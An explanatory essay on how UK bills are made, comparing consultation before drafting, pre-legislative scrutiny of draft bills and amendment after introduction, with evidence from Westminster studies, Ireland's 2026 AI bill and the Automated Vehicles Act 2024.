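# Consulting before drafting or amending after introduction: which order makes better AI law

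## How a bill is made and where it can be changed

A bill is the full legal text of a proposed law. In the United Kingdom, it becomes an Act once both Houses of Parliament have agreed to it and the monarch has given assent. Governments write most of the bills that pass. They can let other people shape a bill before it is introduced, by consulting on the policy or publishing a draft for comment, or afterwards, through amendments in the legislature. Legislators in the UK, Canada, the European Union and some American states have tried both orders on artificial intelligence, which raises the question of which order makes better law. The UK's procedure is a good one to learn first because it has a place for each kind of outside input.

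### Before Parliament sees the bill

Work on a bill begins in a government department, where officials develop a policy. The department may publish a green paper, which sets out options, and later a white paper, which sets out firmer plans. The public can comment on either paper before any legal text exists.

The time people get to reply to a consultation varies. A government code recommended twelve weeks until 2012, when ministers replaced that figure with a principle that the time should be "proportionate". In *The Legislative Process* (2017), the House of Lords Constitution Committee backed a minimum of six weeks in all but exceptional cases. Sargeant and Pannell (2022), in *The legislative process*, a study for the Institute for Government and the Bennett Institute, give an example of a shorter consultation, on a white paper about trade within the UK. Ministers allowed five weeks for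 replies, in July and August 2020, while Parliament was in recess.

The department also needs a slot in the government's programme for the parliamentary session. According to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the manual for civil servants who run bills, there are around twice as many bids as slots. A cabinet committee on parliamentary business chooses among the bids, and another cabinet committee must agree the policy itself. The department can then send instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist lawyers who write government bills. Counsel send back draft clauses, the department comments, and Counsel redraft until there is a final version.

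At this point the government may choose to publish the text as a draft bill. A draft bill has not formally entered Parliament, but a parliamentary committee can examine it in a process called pre-legislative scrutiny. The committee may be an existing select committee of the House of Commons or a joint committee of both Houses set up for this. It takes evidence, usually in public, and needs at least three to four months, not counting long recesses. The UK government expects the committee not to revisit the bill's overall aim or become too involved in fine drafting points, though it may recommend changes and additions. Ministers then decide what to accept. Publishing a draft does not secure a slot for the final bill, so the department has to bid for one while the committee is still at work. Pre-legislative scrutiny is less suitable for some bills, such as those that must become law quickly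 or that carry out an international commitment with little room for choice.

### From introduction to regulations

A bill's passage formally starts with its introduction at first reading, when a clerk reads out the short title and there is no debate. About two weekends later, MPs debate the bill's general principles at second reading. They cannot change the text at this stage, but they can reject the bill outright. Writing in 2022, Sargeant and Pannell found that a government had last lost a second reading vote in 1986, on a bill about Sunday shopping.

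At committee stage, the Commons sends most bills to a public bill committee, which can hear witnesses and then goes through the text clause by clause, agreeing, changing or removing each one. Party whips choose the members in proportion to party strength in the House, so a government with a majority in the Commons has one in the committee too. The bill then returns to the whole House for report stage. Any MP can propose an amendment, and the Speaker selects which ones the House will discuss. Report stage is normally the last chance to amend the bill in the Commons, since third reading allows only rare corrections of wording.

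The bill, which can start in either House, then goes through the same stages in the other. Amending works differently in the Lords than in the Commons. The government usually lacks a majority in the Lords and cannot impose a timetable, and peers tend to hold contested votes at report stage. They can also amend the bill at third reading, mostly to tidy it up or to let ministers keep promises made earlier in the debates.

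If the second House has changed the bill, the first House must consider those changes. It can accept them, reject them or offer an alternative, and the bill goes back and forth until the two Houses agree on one text, a process known at Westminster as ping-pong. The bill falls if one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative.

Royal Assent turns the bill into an Act, but its main provisions normally take effect at least two months later. Many of them depend on delegated powers, which let ministers make detailed rules later through regulations. Parliament scrutinises regulations much more lightly than bills and, as Sargeant and Pannell point out, cannot amend them. Some bills leave so much to regulations that Lords committees have called them skeleton bills. With these bills, ministers may make the important decisions after all the stages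 described so far.

### Three routes into a bill

Policy consultation, scrutiny of a draft bill and amendment after introduction are quite different, though all three are often loosely called "consultation".

In a policy consultation, people respond to proposals for what a law should do. These proposals can win wide agreement because nobody has had to define their terms. For example, everyone may favour strict rules for "high-risk" systems but disagree once a clause defines which systems those are.

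Publishing a draft bill lets people read the actual clauses. Martin Hoskins, who had advised parliamentary committees on two draft surveillance bills, told the Lords inquiry that with a draft "at least there are words within which we can work". The UK Parliament report welcomed green and white papers but said they do not replace scrutiny of a draft, because only a draft shows how the policy will operate in law. But the Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the inquiry that committees on draft bills often care more about broad principles than about wording, so a lawyer with a point about one clause may still struggle to get a hearing.

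Amendment after introduction also changes the bill's wording, but by then the government has publicly endorsed the text, and every change needs a formal decision by a committee or a House. Before introduction, ministers can ignore consultation replies and reject a scrutiny committee's recommendations. After introduction, if a majority in either House votes for an amendment, the change goes into the bill, and ministers then have to accept it, reverse it or bargain.

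Most laws combine these routes, sometimes within a single Act. Sargeant and Pannell describe a 2014 Act on lobbying that began with a plan for a register of consultant lobbyists, which had gone through long development and consultation. Ministers later decided to add limits on campaigning by groups other than political parties. That part went through a less rigorous process, and the government did not expect how angrily charities would react. A yes-or-no answer on whether the government consulted on the Act is nearly useless, because it consulted properly on only one part. It is more informative to ask at which stage ministers or legislators made the main decisions, and who could see a text at that point.

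### Why the stage matters

Before a bill is introduced, a minister who changes course can present the change as listening. After introduction, the same change is harder to make, partly for administrative reasons. Every government amendment, apart from minor and technical fixes, needs clearance from the cabinet committee on parliamentary business, and also from a policy committee if it alters agreed policy. Ministers get six working days to respond, officials allow at least four more before tabling, and Parliamentary Counsel have to draft the new text. The UK government tells departments to keep such amendments to a minimum. It will usually let them correct a serious problem at committee stage in the first House, but is very unlikely to do so later. It is also very unlikely to approve new policy ideas at any stage. It can still make concessions to MPs and peers until almost the end of the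 bill's passage.

Ministers also have political reasons to resist changing a bill after introduction. Sargeant and Pannell observe that a concession is easily seen as weakness or a U-turn, and that a minister may have to use political capital to persuade colleagues to reopen a bill they have already approved. They conclude that Parliament may have most influence before a bill is introduced.

A bill seems easier to change early on, but that period ends when ministers commit themselves to a proposal, which for some bills happens well before introduction. The Chartered Institute of Taxation complained to the Lords inquiry about consultations that start only after ministers have settled the central proposal, when outside experts can only limit the damage. An election manifesto can also rule out alternatives. Even during drafting, a department that wants to add a new policy area needs fresh permission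 from the cabinet committee, which will probably refuse unless the addition is operationally necessary.

Once a bill is introduced, amendments must also fall within its scope. Under the House of Commons rule (2022), a committee may make any amendment it thinks fit, provided it is "relevant to the subject matter of the bill". An amendment cannot go beyond that subject matter, but it can go beyond the bill's long title, the formal statement of its purposes. The committee then amends the title to match.

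A bill of October 2019 shows how tightly scope can limit amendments. It set a general election for 12 December. MPs wanted to amend it to give votes to 16- and 17-year-olds and to EU citizens living in the UK, or to hold another referendum on EU membership. The deputy speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, ruled all of these proposals out of scope and allowed only one amendment, which would have moved the election to 9 December (Bush, 2019). By the same logic, MPs who receive a bill on one narrow use of AI cannot turn it into a general AI law, so the choice of subject settles much of what Parliament can debate before the bill is introduced.

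### Four tests of a better law

To compare the routes we need some idea of what "better" means. Four tests are useful, and none of them is enough alone.

*Quality of the text* is the most obvious. Parliamentary Counsel's standard is that good law is necessary, clear, coherent, effective and accessible. Some of this is fairly easy to check, such as whether a definition covers the systems it is meant to cover. But whether a law is "necessary" is a political judgement, and Sargeant and Pannell doubt that anyone could draw up an objective list of standards for bills.

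*Amendment volume*, the number of changes made to a bill during its passage, is the easiest test to apply and to misread. Suppose a government introduces a bill to license delivery drones, and Parliament makes 200 amendments to it.

- Perhaps the drafters forgot that some drones fly without a pilot, and half the clauses refer to "the pilot". The 200 amendments repair a bad first draft.
- Perhaps the draft was sound, but peers noticed that a company refused a licence had no right of appeal. Ministers agreed to create one, and the new right needed changes all through the text. The same number now records good scrutiny.
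- Or perhaps, between second reading and report, a manufacturer began selling drones that fly in coordinated swarms, which nobody had planned for when the bill was written. Here the world changed, and neither the drafters nor the scrutineers deserve the credit or the blame.

The total number of amendments does not show why each one was made, and official labels help only a little. The UK government sorts its amendments into minor and technical, concessionary, essential and desirable, but "essential" covers both corrections of major errors in the bill and responses to unforeseen events.

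One has to read a bill's amendments and ask what prompted each, because counts are unreliable evidence. The name on an amendment may not show whose idea it was. Backbenchers have no Parliamentary Counsel to draft for them, so a minister who accepts a backbencher's idea will often ask for the amendment to be withdrawn and later table a better-worded version, which is recorded as a government amendment. A low total may mean that early scrutiny had already caught the mistakes, or that a government with a large majority hurried the bill through before anyone could find them.

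*Durability* is how long a law's main provisions last before a government or legislature delays, rewrites or repeals them. If a legislature postpones an Act before it takes effect, that is some evidence, but not proof, that it settled the main questions too early or badly. A new government may repeal a well-made law because it dislikes the policy, and a poor law can survive for years because nobody enforces it.

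*Timeliness* covers both how soon a law takes effect and whether it still fits the technology when it does. This test is in tension with the others, since months of pre-legislative scrutiny may well improve the text but also delay it.

Keeping a bill up to date is hardest with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their capabilities may change between a bill's first draft and its enactment, so a definition that was accurate during consultation may miss the systems that matter by Royal Assent. Ministers can leave such definitions to regulations, which are quicker to update, but Parliament then loses the chance to amend the part of the law most likely to need changing.

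## What Westminster's record shows about bills in general

Governments at Westminster have published draft bills regularly since 1997, long enough for researchers to count how often they do so and how often ministers act on the advice they get. Other researchers have traced where the amendments to introduced bills come from. Both groups found that ministers make concessions fairly often. The counts do not show whether bills that a committee saw in draft became better laws, which is harder to establish.

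### How often ministers publish a draft

*Building Legislative Capacity* (Caygill, 2024), an audit of pre-legislative scrutiny in the UK, found that governments published 128 bills in draft between 1997 and 2022, and that parliamentary committees examined 103 of them. Parliament passed 876 Acts in those years, so there were about 15% as many drafts as Acts. Caygill calls this a rough estimate because some drafts never became Acts.

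Sargeant and Pannell give a lower figure of 11.6%. They start in June 2007, when Gordon Brown became prime minister, and count only the drafts that a committee examined and that later became law, which were 44 of the 53 examined. They divide by the number of government bills passed, whereas Caygill divides by all Acts. Most of the gap seems to come from counting scrutinised drafts instead of published ones, since Caygill's 103 scrutinised drafts are just under 12% of the same 876 Acts.

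The long-run average hides large swings. In 2003 Peter Hain, then leader of the House of Commons, promised to announce how many drafts the government would publish each session, and that year ministers published 11 of 33 bills in draft. Two years later, committees examined drafts of two bills out of 53. Under the coalition government of 2010 to 2015, the Lords Constitution Committee used a count of 35 drafts against 121 government bills passed, or 29%. In the 2021–22 session only two bills went through the process, one of them the Online Safety Bill. Announcements are also a poor guide to how many drafts will appear, since Caygill found that ministers promised 24 draft bills in Queen's Speeches between 2010 and 2022 but published 56.

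### What committees get from a draft

Caygill also studied eight draft bills from the 2010–12 session in detail, on subjects including defamation, civil aviation, financial services and the recall of MPs. The committees that examined them made 295 recommendations. In almost half of these (145), the committees called for a change to the legislation itself, and in another 114 they called for a change in policy or practice. Caygill coded the government's reply to each recommendation on a six-point scale.

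| Government's reply | Number | Share of all 295 | Share of the 255 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accepted | 84 | 28% | 33% |
| Partly accepted | 45 | 15% | 18% |
| Neither accepted nor rejected | 48 | 16% | 19% |
| Partly rejected | 35 | 12% | 14% |
| Fully rejected | 43 | 15% | 17% |
| No response | 40 | 14% | – |

The government fully or partly accepted 129 of the 295 recommendations, or about 44% (Caygill gives 43%, apparently by adding the two rounded percentages). If we leave out the 40 that got no answer, it accepted about 51% of the remaining 255. The lower figure is better for judging what a committee gains from its work, since a committee that gets no reply has not yet gained anything. The higher one shows how ministers treat the recommendations they answer. Part of the difference comes from a single report, on draft provisions about running elections, to which the government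 never replied.

Neither rate suggests that ministers are unusually open to persuasion when a bill is in draft, since committees examining drafts did about as well as committees doing other work. Caygill's method comes from a 2013 study by Benton and Russell, who followed seven House of Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010, coded their recommendations and interviewed 56 people. Select committees spend most of their time on inquiries into policy rather than on draft bills. By Caygill's summary, the government formally accepted 40% of the recommendations aimed at it, and about 44% of those that the researchers could check were implemented.

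Caygill reads the figures more favourably. In committee reports on draft bills, 49% of recommendations ask for a change in the law, against only 15% in reports on Acts already in force. Ministers accept about 40% of recommendations in the reports on Acts, so committees on draft bills did slightly better despite asking for far more legislative change. That is a fair point if ministers find changes to a bill harder to concede than, say, new guidance. But Caygill does not give separate acceptance rates for the two, so we cannot tell whether ministers accepted the legal changes or mostly the other recommendations.

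A committee's report can also have effects after ministers have replied to it. In the record of debates on the eight bills, Caygill counted 213 mentions of the committee's report during the passage of the Defamation Bill and 88 during that of the Civil Aviation Bill. Ministers introduced the final aviation bill two days after the committee reported, and Sargeant and Pannell describe the scrutiny of the draft as largely ignored. Yet five of the committee's MPs spoke in the second reading debate, and five sat on the public bill committee that went through the text, which gave them another chance to press arguments that ministers had passed over. Ministers also used the reports, sometimes to resist an amendment on the ground that the committee had not thought it appropriate.

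The Climate Change Bill of 2008 shows how hard it can be to credit a change to one stage. The committee that scrutinised the draft proposed raising the target for cutting carbon emissions by 2050 from 60% to 80%. Ministers kept 60% in the bill they introduced, but at report stage the minister in charge announced that the government would amend it to 80%. A study of replies to recommendations would probably count this as a rejection, and a study of amendments would count it as a success for Parliament, although the change depended on both stages.

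### What changes after introduction

The names on amendments understate Parliament's influence after a bill is introduced because, as section 1 explained, ministers often take over an idea and table it as their own. Sargeant and Pannell report that opposition MPs won an average of 44 amendments per session at committee stage between 1967 and 1971, and only six between 2000 and 2010. Two research projects tried to find out how often ministers' amendments began as someone else's idea.

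*Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) analysed 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills that Parliament considered between 2005 and 2012. Meg Russell and Daniel Gover later wrote a book on the same bills. They told the Lords Constitution Committee in June 2018 that they had logged every amendment, read all the debates and interviewed about 120 people. They then compared amendments with one another to see which government changes responded to something MPs or peers had raised.

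Across the 12 bills, 60% of the substantive government amendments in the final Acts were traceable to parliamentary pressure. These covered about 150 distinct issues, from small changes, such as tighter control over regulations, to major ones, such as the comprehensive ban on smoking in public places in England and Wales and the extension of corporate manslaughter law to deaths in police custody.

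Caygill cites a 2016 finding by Russell and Cowley that around 75% of government amendments are not substantive. They have little policy content and mostly clarify or tidy the text. If that share holds for the same bills, about 25 of every 100 government amendments change the policy, and about 15 of those result from pressure by MPs and peers.

Louise Thompson, a political scientist then at the University of Surrey, traced influence differently, by counting the changes at report stage in the Commons that ministers attributed to debate in committee. In written evidence to the Lords inquiry, Thompson reported over 1,400 such changes from 2000 to 2012 in a study of more than 140 government bills, or about ten per bill. J. A. G. Griffith had found about three per bill in a similar study published in 1974.

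This method probably misses some changes, because when time runs out at report stage, MPs vote on large groups of amendments without debating them, and the minister cannot say where they came from. It may also include some that it should not, since a minister can easily thank a committee for a change the department already wanted. The rise from three to ten also does not clearly show that committees became three times as influential. Sargeant and Pannell cite a separate finding by Thompson that the average number of ministerial promises to bring forward amendments at report stage fell by a third between 1967–71 and 2000–10. Ministers seem to have promised less in committee while giving committees more credit afterwards.

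Thompson gives an example of how such a change happens. When a public bill committee took evidence on the Health and Social Care Bill in January 2008, an MP asked the judge Lady Justice Smith whether she would change anything else. She said that certain members of the panels judging health professionals' fitness to practise should be "legally qualified" rather than "professionally qualified", which was the bill's wording. No MP had raised this at second reading. The opposition proposed an amendment, and the minister agreed with it, had it redrafted and brought it back at report stage in February, when it passed. A committee examining a draft bill could have caught the same mistake if it had asked the same witness.

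Bills on which committees hear witnesses get more amendments. In Thompson's figures, quoted by Sargeant and Pannell, bills averaged 79 government amendments when the committee took oral evidence and 58 when it took none. Witnesses may find faults that would otherwise remain, or committees may hear witnesses on longer and more complicated bills, which would need more amendments anyway.

### Why the figures do not settle the question

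Caygill's 44% is the share of Parliament's requests that ministers granted, while Russell and Gover's 60% is the share of the government's own substantive changes that began with pressure from Parliament. Because the two percentages measure different things, comparing them does not show that amendment after introduction works better.

Suppose a committee asks for ten changes to a draft bill and gets four, a success rate of 40%. After another bill is introduced, MPs and peers propose 100 changes. Ministers make five substantive amendments, three of which respond to those proposals. Russell and Gover's measure is the share of ministers' substantive amendments that respond to such proposals, so the second bill scores 60%. That is higher than the first bill's 40%, although Parliament got only three of the 100 changes it asked for and changed less of the bill.

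Both measures also miss changes that ministers make because they expect opposition. Before a bill is introduced, officials write a handling strategy, which sets out who is likely to oppose it and which concessions the government could offer. Russell told the Lords committee that officials often know which concessions they will probably make later. So some amendments that look like victories for Parliament may be concessions ministers had in reserve from the start. In other cases ministers drop a proposal before anyone can amend it. A June budget included a plan to cut housing benefit by 10% for the long-term unemployed, but ministers left it out of the Welfare Reform Bill, so no list of amendments would show the change. Russell thinks this kind of anticipation is probably Parliament's most important influence, and the hardest to measure.

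Even a perfect count of accepted recommendations would be a poor measure of quality. Earlier researchers cited by Caygill pointed out that committees can raise their score by making weak recommendations, which are easier to accept. Ministers may also accept a recommendation and do nothing about it, or reject it and carry it out later. Some evidence suggests that more demanding recommendations are implemented less often. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded Benton and Russell's research, reported in *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* that the government implemented a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change, compared with 44% of all the recommendations the researchers could check.

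The draft Communications Data Bill is an extreme case. Caygill cites a count by Mulley and Kinghorn in which the government accepted 136 of 144 recommendations on it, a far higher rate than for the eight bills above. Ministers then dropped the bill before introducing it. The acceptance rate does not show whether this was a success for early scrutiny or a great deal of work for no law.

#### Which bills get a draft

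The most serious difficulty is that governments choose which bills to publish in draft. According to Sargeant and Pannell, bills that do not get a place in the session's programme may be offered publication in draft instead, so the bills published in draft tend to be ones that can wait. Governments usually want their main manifesto promises in law quickly, and in the form they designed. Paul Burstow, a former health minister, told the Lords Constitution Committee that the process works best where there is not a "very high level of political capital invested". If bills published in draft later pass easily, the draft may have helped, or they may have been likely to pass easily anyway.

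Manifesto bills can go through a lot of preparation outside Parliament even when ministers don't publish them in draft. *Evidence-informed or value-based?* (Begley, Bochel, Bochel and colleagues, 2019) examines three flagship Acts of newly elected governments, none of which was published in draft: one from 1998 that created the national minimum wage, one from 2010 on academy schools and one from 2016 that cut welfare benefits. Labour and the think tank IPPR had spent years working out much of how the minimum wage would operate while the party was in opposition, and people from business and other affected groups had helped with the proposals or been consulted. The government then left the rate to be decided with advice from an independent commission. The Commons committee stage took more than 70 hours, and the Act is widely seen as a success. A study that classified it only as "no draft" would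 wrongly attribute that success to skipping early scrutiny.

Governments have published some very contentious bills in draft. The Cabinet Office published more drafts than any other department between 2010 and 2022, many of them on constitutional questions, and the Home Office published several on surveillance and terrorism. After the Communications Data Bill failed, the government published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill in 2015, and three committees examined it. Sargeant and Pannell write that the committees proposed 198 changes, that the government adopted the vast majority, and that this helped a technical and controversial bill to pass. They add that so much scrutiny was possible only because ministers were under little pressure to pass the bill quickly.

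Bills published in draft include uncontroversial technical ones, which would probably have attracted few amendments anyway, and highly controversial ones, which would attract many however well they were prepared. Comparing the average number of amendments to bills with and without drafts would therefore mix the effect of publishing a draft with the effect of the type of bill, and it isn't clear in which direction the result would be wrong.

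A fairer test would pair bills of similar length, subject and controversy, one published in draft and one not, and follow the resulting Acts for some years. Researchers could then count how often Parliament had to correct or repeal the Acts, and how often people went to court over their meaning. None of the studies described here does this. Russell and Gover considered whether a bill had been published in draft when they chose their sample, but 12 bills are too few to separate the effect of a draft from other influences. Caygill found little quantitative research on the effects of pre-legislative scrutiny in the UK.

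Nobody systematically checks how Acts turn out. Ruth Fox, then director of the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, told a Lords committee in 2018 that two or five years after a bill becomes law, there is usually no good assessment of whether scrutiny made any real difference to how the law works.

### The case for drafts, and the doubts

The Lords Constitution Committee has long favoured publishing bills in draft, and in 2004 it recommended that this should be the norm. By 2017 it asked only that the government "think critically" about the value of pre-legislative scrutiny for each bill, and accepted that some would not need it. The committee argued that reports on drafts improve the later debates as well as the text. It also disagreed with witnesses who thought the process unsuited to technical bills. In its view these bills should benefit most, because a committee on a draft has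 more time to look at the wording than MPs will have later. AI bills seem good candidates by that argument, since so much depends on their definitions.

Sargeant and Pannell would go further and require the government to publish every bill in draft, with a waiver for emergencies. To save time, they suggest letting a committee choose between a full four-month inquiry, a shorter inquiry into selected clauses, and one or a few evidence sessions. Most of the people they interviewed thought that scrutiny in draft led to a better bill. This is some evidence, because people involved in the process can see mistakes being caught, but they cannot see whether the same mistakes would have been caught at committee stage or in the Lords had there been no draft.

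Some former ministers are less keen on scrutiny of draft bills. Steve Webb, pensions minister in the coalition, told the Lords Constitution Committee that his department had often shown drafts to the Association of Pension Lawyers. He said that by the time a bill reached Parliament, a pensions barrister had already checked any clause an MP might question, so a committee on the draft could add little. Webb also found that seven of the 14 witnesses who gave evidence on one draft bill repeated it to the public bill committee about three months later. Burstow suggested that a bill scrutinised in draft could skip the second round of evidence, and the Lords committee saw much merit in this.

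That saving has been hard to find in practice. Bills that Caygill tracked from draft to introduction still had an average of 17 days of debate and committee work in Parliament. That time varied with the length of the bill, and Caygill could not tell whether a draft had reduced it. If a draft does not save time in Parliament, the months spent on it make the whole process longer.

Sargeant and Pannell found that, since June 2007, an average of 133 days had passed between the publication of a draft bill and the committee's report. The shortest gap was 37 days, for a bill on dangerous dogs, and the longest was 447 days, for one on terrorism suspects. Ministers rarely manage to publish a draft and introduce the final bill in the same session, and a government can lose power in between. The Labour government published a draft Civil Law Reform Bill in December 2009. The committee reported in May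 2010, just after Labour had lost power, and no government ever introduced the bill.

Publishing a draft bill also takes staff. The small number of Parliamentary Counsel have to produce the text twice, and bills already in the current session's programme normally come first, so a department cannot count on getting a draft written just because ministers like the idea. The department also needs officials to support the committee's inquiry, and Burstow thought that shrinking departments were likely to advise ministers against a draft for that reason. Ministers may also worry that months of public scrutiny will give opponents time to organise.

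The House of Lords Reform Bill is the standard example of a draft that did not help. In 2011 the coalition published the draft alongside a white paper, and a joint committee of both Houses examined it. The bill was introduced in 2012 and passed its second reading in the Commons, where members mentioned the committee's report 40 times during the debate. But many of the government's own MPs opposed the bill, and Labour would not support the motion to set its timetable. Without a timetable, opponents could have talked for as long as they liked, so ministers withdrew the bill. David Lidington, a later leader of the Commons, told the Lords inquiry that there had been no majority for any particular version of reform.

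It would be unfair to blame the joint committee for this. Scrutiny can improve a bill's clauses and perhaps show ministers where the opposition lies, but it cannot produce votes that are not there. In Lidington's view, scrutiny of the draft surveillance bill did allow a consensus to emerge. Surveillance was also bitterly contested, so controversy alone does not explain why one bill passed and the other failed.

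### Ireland, where early scrutiny is the norm

The selection problem would be much smaller if ministers could not choose which bills receive early scrutiny, and Ireland has come close to this. Its parliament, the Oireachtas, began using pre-legislative scrutiny in 2011 and made it a regular part of the process from late 2013. A minister must send the outline of a government bill, called a general scheme, to the relevant committee, which decides whether to examine it. Budget bills are exempt, and the Dáil, the lower house, can agree to waive the requirement for other bills. Sargeant and Pannell treat a general scheme as the equivalent of a British draft bill, but the committee sees it before formal drafting begins, so in the terms used in section 1 it falls somewhere between a white paper and a draft.

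Shane Martin, a political scientist at the University of Essex, studied the results for the parliament's research service. The Houses of the Oireachtas (2018) reported in a summary of his work that committees made 467 recommendations in 50 cases during the parliament of 2011 to 2016. The government later published a bill in 31 of those cases, and ministers took up 146 of the 350 recommendations made in them, or about 42%. Including recommendations on schemes that had not yet led to a bill lowers the figure to 31%.

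Lynch and Martin (2020), in *Can Parliaments be Strengthened?*, covered the same years by comparing committee reports with the bills that followed, and added a detailed case study of the law on gender recognition. They concluded that early scrutiny can change bills substantially. Their method is stronger than coding the government's replies because it measures changes in the bill itself, so a recommendation that a minister accepts but never acts on doesn't count as influence.

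The Irish rate of 42% is very close to Caygill's 44%, but the comparison can't rule out that British ministers raise their rate by picking easy bills, because the Irish bills were also selected. The Irish figures come from years when the system was still new, and only about one in five of the government bills passed in that parliament had been through early scrutiny. Repeating the study for the years since 2016 would be much more informative.

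Making scrutiny the norm in Ireland did not remove time pressure either. Committees were expected to finish in eight weeks but often took much longer. In September 2022 the Dáil changed its rules so that a minister could introduce a bill after eight weeks even if the committee had not reported.

#### The Irish AI bill of 2026

An Irish AI bill went through this system in 2026. The EU's AI Act already applied directly in Ireland, and the bill was meant to set up the bodies and penalties to enforce it, including a national AI office. It added no new duties for companies and would not set the rules for frontier AI. Lynch and Davis (2026) give the dates in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Oireachtas. The minister referred the general scheme to a committee on 28 January, and the government published it on 4 February. The committee held hearings on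 4 February, 15 April, 6 May and 13 May, and invited public comments. At the last hearing, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (2026) raised concerns about the independence, coherence and transparency of the proposed oversight system.

The government published the 139-section bill on 19 June. When Lynch and Davis finished their briefing four days later, the committee had not yet published its report. They wrote that they had not had time for the detailed comparison with other EU countries they had planned. The Dáil held its second-stage debate on 24 June. The bill completed its remaining Dáil stages on 30 June and had its second-stage debate in the Seanad, the upper house, on 1 July, according to the Chartered Governance Institute (2026). The president signed it into law on 21 July.

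The scheme had been public for 135 days before the bill was published, and the bill then became law in 32 days. Parliament made no amendments, which the law firm Matheson, in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), called somewhat unusual. The Dáil began debating the bill five days after it was published and finished six days later, which left members very little time to find anything to amend, so the lack of amendments alone doesn't show that early scrutiny had perfected the bill. The hearings may well have helped, since drafters could have changed the text between February and June in response to what witnesses said. Checking this would require comparing the scheme with the published bill clause by clause, as Lynch and Martin did for earlier laws.

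## The Automated Vehicles Act 2024: years of consultation before a bill

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest British case of consulting first on an AI law. It covers self-driving vehicles on roads in Great Britain, not frontier AI models. Much of the preparation happened outside government departments. In 2018 a government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, asked two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law.

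### Three rounds before a bill

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission publish provisional proposals, invite comments, publish the replies with an analysis, and then revise the proposals. They did this three times for self-driving vehicles. A November 2018 paper on safety and legal liability drew 178 written responses, an October 2019 paper on driverless passenger services drew 109, and a December 2020 paper setting out a full regulatory framework drew 117. The Commissions received 404 responses in total and held more than 350 meetings. In January 2022 they published their final report, *Automated Vehicles*, which made 75 recommendations.

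Some of the responses changed the scheme. The second paper proposed special licensing rules for driverless passenger services, separate from those for freight and private cars. Many respondents found these distinctions too complicated to apply, so the Commissions replaced them with a single licence for every vehicle with no responsible person on board. The third paper proposed that directors could face prosecution for neglect if their company misled the regulator. Developers objected that this might catch directors who had little to do with safety and miss the engineers who worked on it. The Commissions rewrote the definition of a senior manager and, for most managers, dropped neglect as a ground for prosecution. Replacing the licensing scheme after the bill was introduced would have meant rewriting a whole part of it by amendment.

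The government also gave the Commissions a limited remit. It did not ask them whether self-driving vehicles were a good idea, and it kept data protection, cybersecurity and land use largely for itself.

Ministers replied in August 2022 in the Department for Transport's *Connected and automated mobility 2025* (2022) and committed to new legislation. Wong's *UK lays out ambitions for Connected and Automated Mobility*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, said the government had expressly accepted "the vast majority" of the recommendations for legislation. The department's later *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* said more modestly that the Act adopted "many of the recommendations". Neither gives a number, so we know that ministers took up most of the scheme but not how many of the 75 recommendations they accepted.

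### Who is responsible when nobody is driving

Road traffic law assumes that a vehicle has a driver, whom the police can prosecute if it runs a red light. If software is driving, there may be nobody to prosecute, or only a passenger who had no reason to watch the road. The Commissions' main task was to decide who should be responsible instead.

Under their scheme, a company that wants its vehicle to drive itself must show a regulator that the vehicle can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. If the regulator agrees, the company becomes the vehicle's *authorised self-driving entity* and is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two.

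The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the system is driving, users-in-charge have immunity from offences such as speeding and dangerous driving. They must still be sober and hold a driving licence, and they must take over if the system gives them a clear warning in good time. If there is no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey and everyone inside is a passenger.

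The Law Commissions' summary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of a speed camera that catches a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police write to the registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. If the software seems to be at fault, the police pass the case to a regulator, which asks the company what went wrong. The regulator can issue a warning or a civil penalty, or in extreme cases suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The Commissions wanted the company to fix the fault for every car running the same software, which fining one driver would not achieve.

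A regulator can only do this if companies tell it the truth, so the Commissions recommended a *duty of candour*. A company would commit a crime if it withheld safety information from the regulator or gave it false information, unless it could show that it had taken proper care. The senior person who signs the company's safety case would face prosecution on similar terms. The offence would be more serious if it led to a death or serious injury. For example, if a company hid tests showing that its sensors worked badly at night, and one of its vehicles then hit a tree in the dark because of that fault and killed the people inside, the more serious offence would apply. This would be so even if the hidden tests had involved a cyclist and a pedestrian.

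For serious or complex collisions, the Commissions wanted a specialist, independent investigator who would look for lessons and leave blame to others.

These parts depend on one another. It would be hard to give the user-in-charge immunity unless a company took over responsibility, and hard to regulate the company if it could hide its test results. Legislators would struggle to build such a scheme one amendment at a time. As the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes it, the Act keeps the basic design: authorisation before a vehicle goes on the road, regulation while it is in use and independent investigation of incidents.

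### The careful and competent driver

The Commissions found it much harder to say how safe a vehicle must be before it may drive itself. Their third paper offered three possible standards, and 89 people and organisations replied.

| Preferred standard | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | 25% |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 | 6% |
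| Safer than the average human driver | 24 | 27% |
| A variation or another approach | 38 | 43% |

The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or distracted, so the standard of a competent and careful driver is much higher than the average. Developers worried that a high standard would keep useful vehicles off the road while human drivers kept killing people. Others doubted that the public would tolerate a machine that was only slightly safer than a person. Proposals for how much safer than human drivers the vehicles should be ranged from 5% to 75%.

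No option had majority support, and the Law Commissions concluded that the choice between them was political. They recommended that the Act require the transport secretary to publish a safety standard as guidance, and that regulators be able to measure vehicles against it.

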